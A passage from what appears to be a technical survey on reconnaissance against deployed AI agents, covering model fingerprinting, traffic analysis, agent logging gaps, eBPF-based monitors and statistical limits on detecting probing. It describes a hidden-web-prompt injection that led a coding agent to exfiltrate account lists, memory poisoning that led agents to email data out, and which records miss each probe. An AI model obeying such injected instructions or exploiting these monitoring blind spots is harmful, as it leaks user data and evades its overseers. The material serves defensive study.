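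In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify an agent's model from its tool calls instead of its prose. They tell the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into one field of a tool call. Models split text into tokens, the units they read and write, in different ways, and some garble such strings. The tool rejects the garbled call with an error, and the model tries again. The repairs it tries, and their order, differ even between two sizes of the same model. Using the first error alone, the researchers identified the right model 66.8% of the time and couldn't distinguish two models of the same family at all. Adding the sequence of repairs raised overall accuracy to 96.0%.

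| Test | Candidate models | What the agent receives | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, as Li and colleagues tested it | 27 | 8 fixed questions | 36.6% |
| AdaptPrint, by Li and colleagues | 27 | 3 opening questions with follow-ups | 80.6% |
| Forensics, by White and colleagues | 6 | A few turns of ordinary conversation | 98% |
| AgentTrace, by Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 10 copying tasks | 92.8% |
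| AgentTrace, by Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 50 copying tasks | 96.0% |

The accuracies in the table can't be compared directly because the tests used different numbers of candidate models and different conditions. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time with six models, but only 4% with 27. LLMmap's accuracy fell from over 95% to 36.6% in tests by Li and colleagues, who gave their targets long, realistic system prompts and compared them with references collected under a generic one. When they used references from many different prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. AdaptPrint is their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

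Each method also works best on models for which the attacker has references. The 27 candidates in the AdaptPrint study include no Anthropic models, so a retailer's model would not have been on the list if it came from Anthropic. Li and colleagues allow for this by accepting a match only when the best candidate is clearly ahead of the next. White and colleagues' classifier needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt it is meant to recognise, so an attacker cannot use it to identify a company's private instructions.

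These methods differ greatly in how easily the retailer could notice them. AdaptPrint and the forensic conversations would appear in its chat log as a few relevant questions from a shopper. AgentTrace would produce a run of tool calls that fail on malformed input, each with retries, which anyone reviewing the errors would notice easily. It is also the hardest for an outsider to use, because the person running it must see what the agent sends to its tools and which errors come back, and a shopper using the chat window would normally see neither. Zhao and colleagues designed it for auditors who suspect that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

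### Websites that identify their visitors

Suppose the retailer now gives its agent a browser so it can trace parcels on couriers' websites. The operator of any site the agent opens can study its behaviour. In their main experiment, Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon while a small script recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and pauses. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the model behind each session.

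The study's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for the most recognisable model on one of the four sets of tasks. F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier found with the share of its attributions to that model that were correct. The average across all models and tasks was 0.75, about ten times what guessing would achieve. The average was only 0.27 after 10 recorded events and rose to 0.72 after 100, so a courier's website would have little evidence for identifying the model behind a brief visit to look up one parcel.

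Timing was the most informative feature, because models differ in how long they pause before acting and how much those pauses vary. Random delays confused a classifier that hadn't been trained on them, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, because it then relied on where and what the agent clicked. Changing the harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks, hurt the classifier more. A classifier trained on one harness fell almost to chance on another, and training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need examples of the retailer's model running in software similar to the retailer's. It would also need to know already that the visitor was an agent, since Lugoloobi and colleagues included no human visitors.

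The retailer's prompt log can't show any of this, because it records messages to the agent and the agent's replies, and here nobody sends the agent a message. The site's operator collects the events and runs the classifier on machines the retailer doesn't control. The script runs in the agent's browser, so a record of network connections might show its reports leaving. But commercial sites commonly use scripts to measure how visitors use a page, and the reports from those scripts would look much the same.

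In CAPTA, a method by Yan and colleagues, a website presents a visiting agent with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer before serving the page it requested. The questions appear as a verification step, like the CAPTCHA puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. Asked to pick a colour of the rainbow 20 times, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red.

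To identify the model, the site adds up how probable each of the agent's answers would be for every candidate:

score(m) = log P_m(x₁) + log P_m(x₂) + … + log P_m(x_n)

Here x₁ to x_n are the agent's answers, and P_m(x) is the estimated probability that model m gives answer x, based on earlier tests. The site guesses the candidate with the highest score. Yan and colleagues add one to every count so that an answer a model has never given gets a small probability instead of zero. For the rainbow question, with seven options and 50 earlier tests per model, a model that chose blue every time gets a probability of 51/57 for blue, and one that never chose it gets 1/57. A single answer of "blue" makes the first model 51 times as likely as the second. Two independent questions that separate the models this well would raise that to about 2,600 times.

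Real questions don't separate every pair of models so cleanly, but ten of them identified the right model among 25 with an average accuracy of 99.0%. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99% for every model, including two neighbouring versions of Grok that the method had sometimes confused. Yan and colleagues then tested four widely used agent programs with seven models. All four completed the verification, and 30 answers over three visits identified the model 99.7% of the time. The study doesn't test whether identifying the model helps a site attack the agent more effectively.

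A log of customers' messages would not show this exchange either. The retailer could find it only in a record of what its tools send and receive, which would show a courier's page requiring an answer about colours before displaying a parcel's status. CAPTA is more accurate than silent tracking, but this odd request also makes it easier to detect, provided that the retailer stores the content its agent reads from the web.

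### Observers of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words in messages but not the messages' size and timing. Many services send a model's reply piece by piece as the model produces it. With the ciphers in common use, the size of each encrypted piece equals the size of the text plus a constant. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider, a Wi-Fi operator or someone inside a hosting company, therefore sees a sequence of lengths and pauses. The retailer's agent has two such connections, one to the shopper and one to the model provider.

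In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that patterns in encrypted traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation with a model. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from the encrypted traffic alone. They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. In that projection, an observer could identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the models. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection because it extends far beyond their test data and real traffic is messier.

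Topic detection threatens the retailer's customers more than its agent, because it exposes what people discuss rather than how the agent works. Two other studies come closer to reconnaissance. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, could tell which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866, and recognise the kind of work in progress with 94.1% accuracy. This is possible because tool use creates recognisable patterns in the traffic. An agent that draws a picture, for instance, first sends a short text, then pauses, then sends a large burst of data. From such patterns, an observer who has never interacted with the agent could learn that it calls a tool at a certain point in a conversation.

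Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used network traffic to identify which of ten models was running, with 97.7% accuracy. The ten were fairly small open models on the researchers' own server. The researchers recorded the traffic at the earliest point on its path, before the internet could disturb the timing. The result shows that models differ in the timing of their traffic. It is weaker evidence that an observer could distinguish two large commercial models behind a busy provider's network.

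Traffic analysis is also demanding. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), it requires a place on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is only probable and doesn't identify a particular user. Someone who wants fraudulent refunds can learn more by asking the agent a few polite questions. Traffic analysis suits attackers who already control part of a network and want to avoid contact with the agent. It also suits organisations that want to find agents on their own networks, and *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 labelled agent traffic flows, serves that purpose.

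The retailer can't detect someone who only records traffic, and its model provider would have to apply most of the countermeasures. Providers can pad each piece of a reply with random text, send several pieces together or insert dummy messages. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these made their attack less successful but didn't stop it. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, the classifier's score fell by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. They still judge that padding, which OpenAI and Microsoft adopted after their warning, probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

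An attacker who talks to the agent directly can time its replies without intercepting anyone's network traffic. *NetEcho* (2025) cites earlier work that told models apart using only the intervals between tokens. The retailer's software might obscure those intervals by holding each reply until it is complete. If it doesn't, the attacker can measure them while asking an ordinary question about a late parcel, and the retailer's log will show that question but not the measurements, which exist only on the attacker's computer.

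## What agent logs record and what they leave out

A retailer can miss reconnaissance in three ways, and more logging fixes only the first. It may have no record of the activity. It may have records in several logs but no shared identifier or other connection to show that they belong to the same visitor or task. Or it may have a complete, linked record of probing that looks like ordinary business, such as a customer's question.

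The records come from two main layers. The agent's own software can write an application trace, which lists its calls to the model and to tools. The operating system can record processes, files and network connections for any program. Since 2025, several research groups have built systems that combine the two kinds of records.

### What an application trace contains by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, so that a company can read records from different programs together. A trace in these formats consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields each kind of span should have. Some fields are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

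| Operation | Main fields recorded by default | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | Provider, model, conversation identifier if available, token counts, why the reply ended, errors | Messages sent to the model, its replies, the system prompt, the list of tools |
| Tool call | Name and description of the tool, errors | Arguments and results |
| Document search | Data source, errors | Search text, documents found |

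The default is therefore not to record message content. Greptime (2026), a database company, gives an example in which one line of code turns on tracing for OpenAI's software library, but the company warns in a code comment that capturing prompts requires a separate setting. A developer who adds only that line will have a trace of every conversation but none of the message text.

These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a new repository for the current text. The default seems unchanged, since TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes the current format for message content as opt-in. TrueFoundry adds that some programming languages don't support the format yet.

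If a shopper asks the retailer's agent for the largest refund it can give, the default trace shows one model call, with perhaps 1,900 tokens in and 40 out. A question about delivery times would leave almost the same entry. An attacker who files claims for different amounts to find the £50 threshold leaves a series of refund calls, but the trace omits the amounts because they are arguments, and only the amounts make the series look odd. Failures are easier to see because a span must name the error type when an operation fails. The garbled copying tasks in AgentTrace, the fingerprinting method of Zhao and colleagues, would probably appear as a burst of failed calls, even without the strings that caused them.

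The default fields also make it hard to link conversations. None of the fields for these three operations records the shopper's identity or network address. The conversation identifier groups the messages in one conversation, but an attacker who opens a new chat for each question may get a new identifier every time. The retailer's web server probably has the addresses, and its login system has the accounts. To link these records to the conversations, the retailer has to add an account or session identifier to the trace, or match the logs by time, which becomes unreliable when many people are chatting at once.

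### The cost of recording content

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out: storage costs, regulation, and the need to keep user data from people who only need operational data.

Storage grows faster than the conversations. A chat agent's software usually sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message, so a trace that records the full input stores the earlier messages repeatedly. For a conversation of ten equally long turns, the trace would hold 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns of text instead of ten. Every call may also include the system prompt. The retailer can save space by storing only the newest message each time or by truncating long messages, though truncation may remove the part that matters.

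Privacy is the harder problem. Customers complaining about an order give their names and addresses, and sometimes mention illness or money problems. An engineer investigating a slow server has no reason to read any of this. A full trace also contains the system prompt, tool descriptions and tool results, so an attacker who stole a login to the logging system could read most of what they would otherwise have to probe for.

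The retailer could keep the amount and outcome of each refund claim, along with a pseudonymous account number, for months and keep message text for only a few days. The claim records take up little space, reveal little about a customer, and are enough to show someone testing the threshold. But if an attacker asks one question a month, the retailer would have no earlier text to compare, so this arrangement works better against fast probing than slow probing.

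### Memory that leaves no tool call

Some monitors read only the log of tool calls, because it is compact and shows what the agent did. Whether they can detect that an agent used its memory depends on how the memory is retrieved. In some designs, the agent calls a memory-search tool, and the call appears in the log. In others, the surrounding software selects relevant notes and gives them to the model before the agent acts, so there is no call to log. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, uses the term "retrieval observability" for whether the monitor can see the retrieval.

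The study concerns memory poisoning, an attack in which someone plants information in an agent's memory to misdirect a later task. In most of the tests, the planted information led the agent to email data to the attacker. If the agent can get the planted information only through a logged tool, the log should show the agent retrieving it before sending the email. Leong checked 289 successful attacks of this kind, including some in which the agent shared a document instead of sending an email, and found the pattern in all of them.

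The pattern disappeared when the software itself delivered the information. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks with logged retrieval and in none of the 141 without it. Leong kept the planted information out of the searchable memory in the second group, so the agent couldn't have retrieved it through the tool, which limits what the zero shows. The comparison shows that an attack can succeed without leaving the pattern, but not how often real attackers would manage this. The successes also came from a small number of distinct scenarios.

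Even when the pattern is visible, it makes a poor alarm. An agent that looks up a supplier's address and then writes to the supplier produces the same pattern, which appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the recommendation in this one.

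Leong did not test probing, so applying the result to reconnaissance is an inference, but the reasoning about the log still applies. The retailer's document search is a tool, so a shopper who tries to find out which documents the agent can reach will trigger a series of logged searches. But if the software automatically loads notes from earlier conversations, a shopper can try to draw out those notes without triggering a tool call, and the questions would appear only in a record of the messages.

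The remedy is to log each retrieval as a separate operation, whoever starts it. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry already defines spans for retrieval and memory operations. A company that adopts them still has to turn on the opt-in fields to learn what a document search was for, because otherwise the span shows only which source was searched.

### Linking a model's request to its effects

The retailer's support agent has three fixed tools and no way to run commands. Suppose the retailer's developers also use a coding agent that can run any command on their machines. The coding agent's application trace might show that it ran a script successfully, while the operating system's records show a process opening a file of passwords. Neither record links the two events. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic gap and try to close it by watching the agent from outside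 its code.

AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's own machine, at the point where the encryption library holds them as plain text.
2. It records the processes the agent starts and their descendants, along with the files and connections they open.
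3. It links a model's reply to later events using ancestry, timing and matching text. An event is more likely to belong to a reply if the process descends from the agent, if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and if a filename, address or command from the reply appears in it.
4. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

In their security test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led it to a web page. A hidden prompt on that page got the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. An attacker could use this list to plan a further attack, so the test is close to reconnaissance by prompt injection. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. But the study includes only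 this one attack and no set of harmless tasks for comparison, so it gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The average slowdown was 2.9% on three programming tasks, each run three times with and without the system.

AgentSight follows only the agent's descendants. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, study what happens when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Agent-Warden puts a marker on the agent's process and passes it on by four rules:

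- A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
- A file is marked when a marked process writes to it, and it keeps the marker if someone renames it.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Cui and colleagues write the rules as one equation:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is a list with one entry for every process and file, 1 if it has a marker and 0 if it doesn't. C(t) is a grid with a single 1 that shows which way the event at time t could carry a marker. If a script has a marker and writes to a file, the product τ(t) ⊗ C(t) has a 1 in the file's place. The symbol ∨ means "or", so the file's entry becomes 1 and entries that were already 1 stay 1. Under this rule markers can only spread, so a parent process can end up with a marker from a child whose output it never used.

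Cui and colleagues prepared a task in which an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent program on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, an application tracing product, recorded nothing beyond the agent's own software. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, with a slowdown of 0.2 to 3.5%. This shows that Agent-Warden follows its rules reliably, but it isn't a detection rate, because every run used the same prepared chain and Agent-Warden doesn't judge whether a chain is harmful. Agent-Warden also doesn't record prompts, network endpoints or some faster ways of reading files, and its markers on files disappear when the machine restarts.

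*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It reads the exchanges with the model, as AgentSight does, and numbers each independent prompt. The resulting processes, files and connections inherit that number, so later events can be traced to the prompt behind them. Each new prompt gets a new number with a reference to the old one, which keeps events from different prompts separate in a long session.

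In the main test of AgentLoupe, an attacker got an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, whose process doesn't descend from the agent's, later started the script, which opened a connection for the attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. In the other test, it traced a harmful command to an instruction that an earlier session had written into a shared file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links because of the delay and the separate processes. Their argument follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a comparison on such attacks to future work.

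| System | What it links | Evidence | Slowdown | What it misses or leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model replies to events in the agent's descendants | One attack, one error loop, one team of six agents | 0.4–4.9% | Delayed events and unrelated processes |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files, including unrelated readers | One prepared chain, 120 runs | 0.2–3.5% | Prompts, network endpoints, some file access |
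| AgentLoupe | Prompts to processes, files and connections, even after a delay | Two attacks | 4.5–8.0% | Rates of false and missed links |

None of these studies tested what happens when someone asks an agent about itself. When a shopper asks the support agent about refund limits, no new process starts and no file changes, so Agent-Warden would have nothing to follow. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read the traffic to the model, so they could capture the question even if the retailer had left message content out of its application trace. A retailer that left it out for privacy would then be collecting it anyway. All three systems also need deep access to the machine, which a company renting its agent from a hosted platform may not have.

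### What a commercial set of detectors covers

When a platform hosts the agent, the platform's owner can do this monitoring. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists about fifty detectors for agents on Google's Agent Runtime, all still in preview. Some examine processes, scripts and software libraries while the agent runs. Others search logs, including the audit logs that record who used which cloud service. Several would catch forms of reconnaissance:

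| What someone is trying to learn through the agent | Activity that raises a finding | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| How the host system is set up | Running a known local reconnaissance tool | Not given |
| Where keys and passwords are | Commands that search for them | Not given |
| Which services answer on the network | Port scanning | Low |
| What the agent's own account may do | Looking up the account's roles and permissions | Low if authorised, high if not |
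| What lies in other cloud projects | Unauthorised requests to an outside project | Low |
| Which changes the agent can make | Repeated permission errors across services | Medium |

All of these activities happen after an attacker has got an agent to act for them or taken over its account. Google labels the port scans, permission lookups and requests to outside projects as Discovery, and the searches for keys and passwords as Credential Access. No detector on the list covers a stranger asking the agent what tools it has, testing its refusals or trying to identify its model. If the retailer's support agent ran on this platform, someone could map its refund rules through the chat window without triggering any of these detectors. Google refers to other detectors for general AI threats, so the list doesn't cover everything it offers.

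The low default severities are reasonable because developers and automated maintenance also look up permissions and test connections. But a small security team that reads only medium and high findings would miss a port scan that the detector had flagged.

The process monitor analyses data in memory and stores nothing unless it finds an incident. This protects privacy and saves space, but if a series of actions looks suspicious only in hindsight, the monitor will have no record of the individual actions that seemed harmless. The retailer would then have to rely on the separate logs of its cloud services and its agent.

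### The imbalance is older than agents

Guidance on detecting ordinary network attacks also offers little help with reconnaissance. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, examined 333 techniques from version 15.1 of ATT&CK that attackers of healthcare organisations are known to use. For each technique, they counted the data sources ATT&CK lists, meaning the kinds of record in which a defender might find it. Reconnaissance techniques averaged 0.67 data sources, compared with 5.0 for exfiltration, the removal of stolen data. This implies that at least seven of the 21 reconnaissance techniques had none.

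The figure for Discovery was 3.35, five times the figure for Reconnaissance, although both are ways of gathering information. Part of the reason is that, as critics of the kill chain have said, much reconnaissance takes place where the defender has no records. The low figure therefore partly reflects what defenders can observe, not only neglect. Probing a public agent does leave records with its owner, but defenders who have learned from the catalogues to expect little evidence at this stage can easily overlook them.

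A data source is a place to look, so five of them don't guarantee that a defender will catch a technique. The sample is limited to techniques used against one sector. The study is also inconsistent in places. For example, it reports in the text that 11 attackers or malware families used the Windows command shell and in a table that 17 did, though this doesn't affect the averages. MITRE has released several versions of the catalogue since 15.1, so the averages don't describe the current one.

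Rahi and colleagues also ranked techniques by how many attackers used them, and no reconnaissance technique reached their top two priority levels. They warn that this is not a reason to ignore reconnaissance. It scores low because early activity leaves few traces, so investigators seldom connect it with a particular group.

### Gaps between cooperating agents

Suppose the retailer splits the support agent's work among three agents: one talks to shoppers, another looks up orders and a third handles refunds. Each may have a good log, but the refund agent's log shows requests coming from the first agent, not the shopper. If an attacker tested the refund limit through several chats, the requests would look like routine traffic from a trusted agent in that log.

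Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, include this kind of separation in a list of 193 threats. Several of their entries describe records that exist but that a person is unlikely to put together:

- Each agent's view shows the tools it called itself, and no view shows the complete chain.
- A trace viewer summarises a group of calls as something like "Analyze data", and the person on duty doesn't expand it.
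- A dashboard gives a file read and a system command the same prominence.
- A chat window shows a tool's output as an ordinary message without indicating which tool produced it.

Nguyen and colleagues produced the list by having a generative model propose threats from descriptions of such systems and a specialist review those threats. The list includes plausible problems but not how often they occur. The four entries concern people who approve or follow an agent's everyday work, so applying them to someone searching for reconnaissance extends them slightly.

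The usual remedy is a shared trace identifier that each agent passes on with its requests. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can connect separate components this way, as long as every component passes on the identifier. If the refund agent runs on a supplier's platform that drops the identifier, the trace ends at that agent.

### What escapes each kind of record

The table below shows how much of each kind of reconnaissance covered so far would appear in the records a company could keep. "Seen" means a record contains the details that distinguish the activity, even if nobody would find them suspicious. "Partly" means something appears in the record without those details, and "unseen" means nothing useful appears. The entries are based on how each kind of record works, not on tests. "Joined records" are those from systems like AgentSight and AgentLoupe, which capture messages to and from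 the model as well as events on the machine.

| Reconnaissance | Network edge | Trace, default settings | Trace with content | Operating system | Joined records | Main reason a defender would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking the agent up in an index or registry | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Not recorded |
| Contacting a model server directly, bypassing the agent | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Partly | Unseen | Not recorded, if there is no edge log |
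| Asking about tools or limits, or asking questions that identify the model | Partly | Partly | Seen | Unseen | Seen | Linked but not suspicious |
| Testing a refund limit from several accounts | Partly | Partly | Seen | Unseen | Seen | Recorded but not linked |
| Drawing out notes that software loads from memory | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unseen | Partly | Not recorded |
| A website measuring the agent's clicks and pauses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Linked but not suspicious |
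| A website asking the agent questions before showing a page | Partly | Partly | Seen | Partly | Seen | Not recorded by default |
| An outsider timing encrypted traffic | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Not recorded |
| A hijacked agent searching for files and passwords | Unseen | Partly | Partly | Seen | Seen | Recorded but not linked |

The entries for memory are marked "partly" even when full content is logged, because the notes appear in the text sent to the model but nothing shows that the software fetched them from memory. A span for each retrieval would record this. For the hijacked agent, the trace may include the command that started a script but not the files the script opened. The operating system records which files were opened, but not why.

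More detailed records would help little where the reason is "linked but not suspicious". They are more likely to help the retailer detect someone testing the refund limit. For each claim, the retailer could store the amount, an account ID, and an ID for the device or payment card. With those three fields, it could find a series of rising claims spread over several accounts without storing any conversations, provided the accounts share a device or card.

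## When probing cannot be told from ordinary use

Fuller records can help identify someone testing the refund limit, but not someone asking about the agent's tools, because ordinary customers ask about them too. A stronger language model reading the same conversations might do better than today's detectors, but there is a mathematical limit to how much better. Probing is also rare, which would be a problem even for a very good detector.

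### Why better analysis has a ceiling

The argument has four premises:

1. A detector can use only the records it receives.
2. Those records don't contain the client's purpose, so two clients who leave identical records have the same chance of raising an alarm.
3. A detector can therefore separate harmless clients from hostile ones only to the extent that the two groups leave different records, or leave the same records at different rates.
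4. Further analysis of the same records can't increase that difference.

It follows that if the difference is small, every detector that relies on those records will make many mistakes.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of harmless and hostile sessions differ. Any set of possible records, such as all those that include a question about tools, contains some share of the harmless sessions and some share of the hostile ones. TV is the largest gap between these two shares across all such sets. It is 0 if both groups produce every record at the same rate and 1 if their records never overlap.

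Every detector picks such a set, namely the records that make it raise an alarm. The hostile share in that set is its detection rate and the harmless share is its false positive rate, so the first can't exceed the second by more than TV. With equal numbers of harmless and hostile cases, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm. This gives:

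best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) applies this formula to reconnaissance spread over many clients of a web service. The service's owner has only boundary telemetry, which records what enters and leaves the service but not the clients' plans or coordination. If TV is 0, the owner can only guess. The formula is older than AI agents. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) also used TV in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to argue that AI-written text becomes harder to detect as it grows more like human writing.

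The premises are hard to dispute, but it is also hard to show that TV is small in a particular case. Garland (2026) explains in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier with accuracy a proves only that TV is at least 2a − 1. If the retailer's detector is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of probing and ordinary cases, TV is at least 0.10, but it could be 0.80 if the detector is poor. Practical detectors can fail long before they reach the limit. One in the benchmark by Tavakkoli and colleagues caught every attack of the types it had trained on but only 3% of the others. Any given set of records limits how well a detector can perform, but a disappointing detector doesn't prove that the retailer has reached that limit.

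### One session compared with ten

In an invented example, ordinary users ask about tools in 30% of sessions and probers in 60%, and the records show no other difference. TV is then 0.30, and the best possible accuracy is 65%. The best rule flags every session with such a question, which catches 60% of probing sessions and wrongly flags 30% of ordinary ones.

If the retailer can link several sessions to one client, it can count how many include the question. The table assumes that whether a client asks in one session is independent of whether they ask in the next.

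| Linked sessions | Flag the client if the question appears in | Probers flagged | Ordinary users flagged | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 65% |
| 5 | 3 or more | 68% | 16% | 0.52 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 or more | 83% | 15% | 0.68 | 84% |
| 20 | 9 or more | 94% | 11% | 0.83 | 92% |

The main reply to pessimism about detection comes from *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023), which proved that total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, provided it isn't 0 to begin with. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) criticises the earlier pessimistic argument for leaving this out. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if the difference in each session is half as large, about four times as many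 sessions must be linked.

The gain depends on linking sessions to the same attacker. An attacker who opens a new account for every session leaves ten unconnected sessions, each with a TV of 0.30. Well-funded attackers can do this on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to copy the models' abilities.

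The sessions also have to provide separate evidence. If each client either always asks about tools or never does, later sessions add nothing to the first and TV stays at 0.30. Real customers probably fall between this extreme and full independence, since someone curious about how things work will ask more than once. Ten linked sessions would then provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

### Ordinary users are not all alike

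The example gives every ordinary user the same habits, which makes detection look easier than it is. Garland studied the detection of AI-written essays, where a university doesn't know how each student normally writes and some students write much like an AI. The same reasoning should apply to the retailer, some of whose customers behave much like probers. If a share s of customers are within a distance d of the probers, a detector with detection rate b must wrongly flag at least this share of all customers:

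s × (b − d)

In Garland's illustration, s is 10%, d is 0.05 and b is 80%, so the detector wrongly flags at least 7.5% of people. A rule that protects each individual is stricter. If no customer may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the customer most like a prober is at a distance of 0.05, the detection rate can't exceed 6%. Garland chose these inputs to show how the formulas work. The true values are unknown for both students and the retailer's customers.

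An attacker therefore only has to resemble some real customers, not the average one. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) makes a similar point about groups of accounts. It uses real chatbot conversations to test monitors for detecting attempts to copy a model's abilities by querying it from many accounts. One monitor looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries. When a simulated harmless group ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for a copying campaign.

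Khilar also gives a limit on detection when there are such lookalikes. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share p of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share f of weeks, the monitor can detect at most f/p of the attacks. With lookalikes in one week out of ten and a 1% limit on false alarms, it can detect at most 10% of attacks. The retailer's nightly quality tests might be one such group, though the retailer can recognise those by their account. It can't recognise a consumer magazine that is comparing shopping assistants in the same way.

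### When probing is rare

The accuracy formula assumes equal numbers of harmless and hostile cases, but real traffic is far from evenly split. Suppose that 50 in 100,000 sessions are probing, half the rate in the earlier invented example of 10,000 conversations a day, and that the detector again catches 90% of the probing sessions.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
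|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |

On a test with equal numbers of probing and ordinary sessions, the detector in the first row would be right 94.5% of the time, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. In deployment, where only 0.05% of sessions are probing, about 22 of every 23 alarms would be false. Accuracy is uninformative at these proportions, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.95% of sessions.

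The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare something is when judging a test for it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through its consequences for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, so 2 in every 100,000 records were hostile. Even if a detector caught every hostile record, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate makes little difference; at the lower false positive rate, raising it from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

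Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits how well it performs. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, a detector can fail even when staff have time to check every alarm.

His figures are assumptions, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He also wrote that proving detectors can't meet the standard would take as much work as proving they can. But his argument depends only on attacks being rare, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) considers his warning still valid. Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes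 "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

Linking each client's sessions makes the rarity of probers less of a problem, but it helps less than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 10,000 clients with ten sessions each, and five clients are probers. The earlier rule, which flags any client who asks about tools in at least five sessions, would catch about four probers and wrongly flag about 1,500 customers. Raising the threshold to eight sessions would cut the false alarms to about 16, but it would catch fewer than one of the five probers on average.

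### What imitation costs the attacker

A common objection is that attackers rarely imitate users perfectly, and the detector is reduced to guessing only if they do. Any remaining difference helps a defender who can wait. Khilar estimates the average wait as:

weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/f) / D

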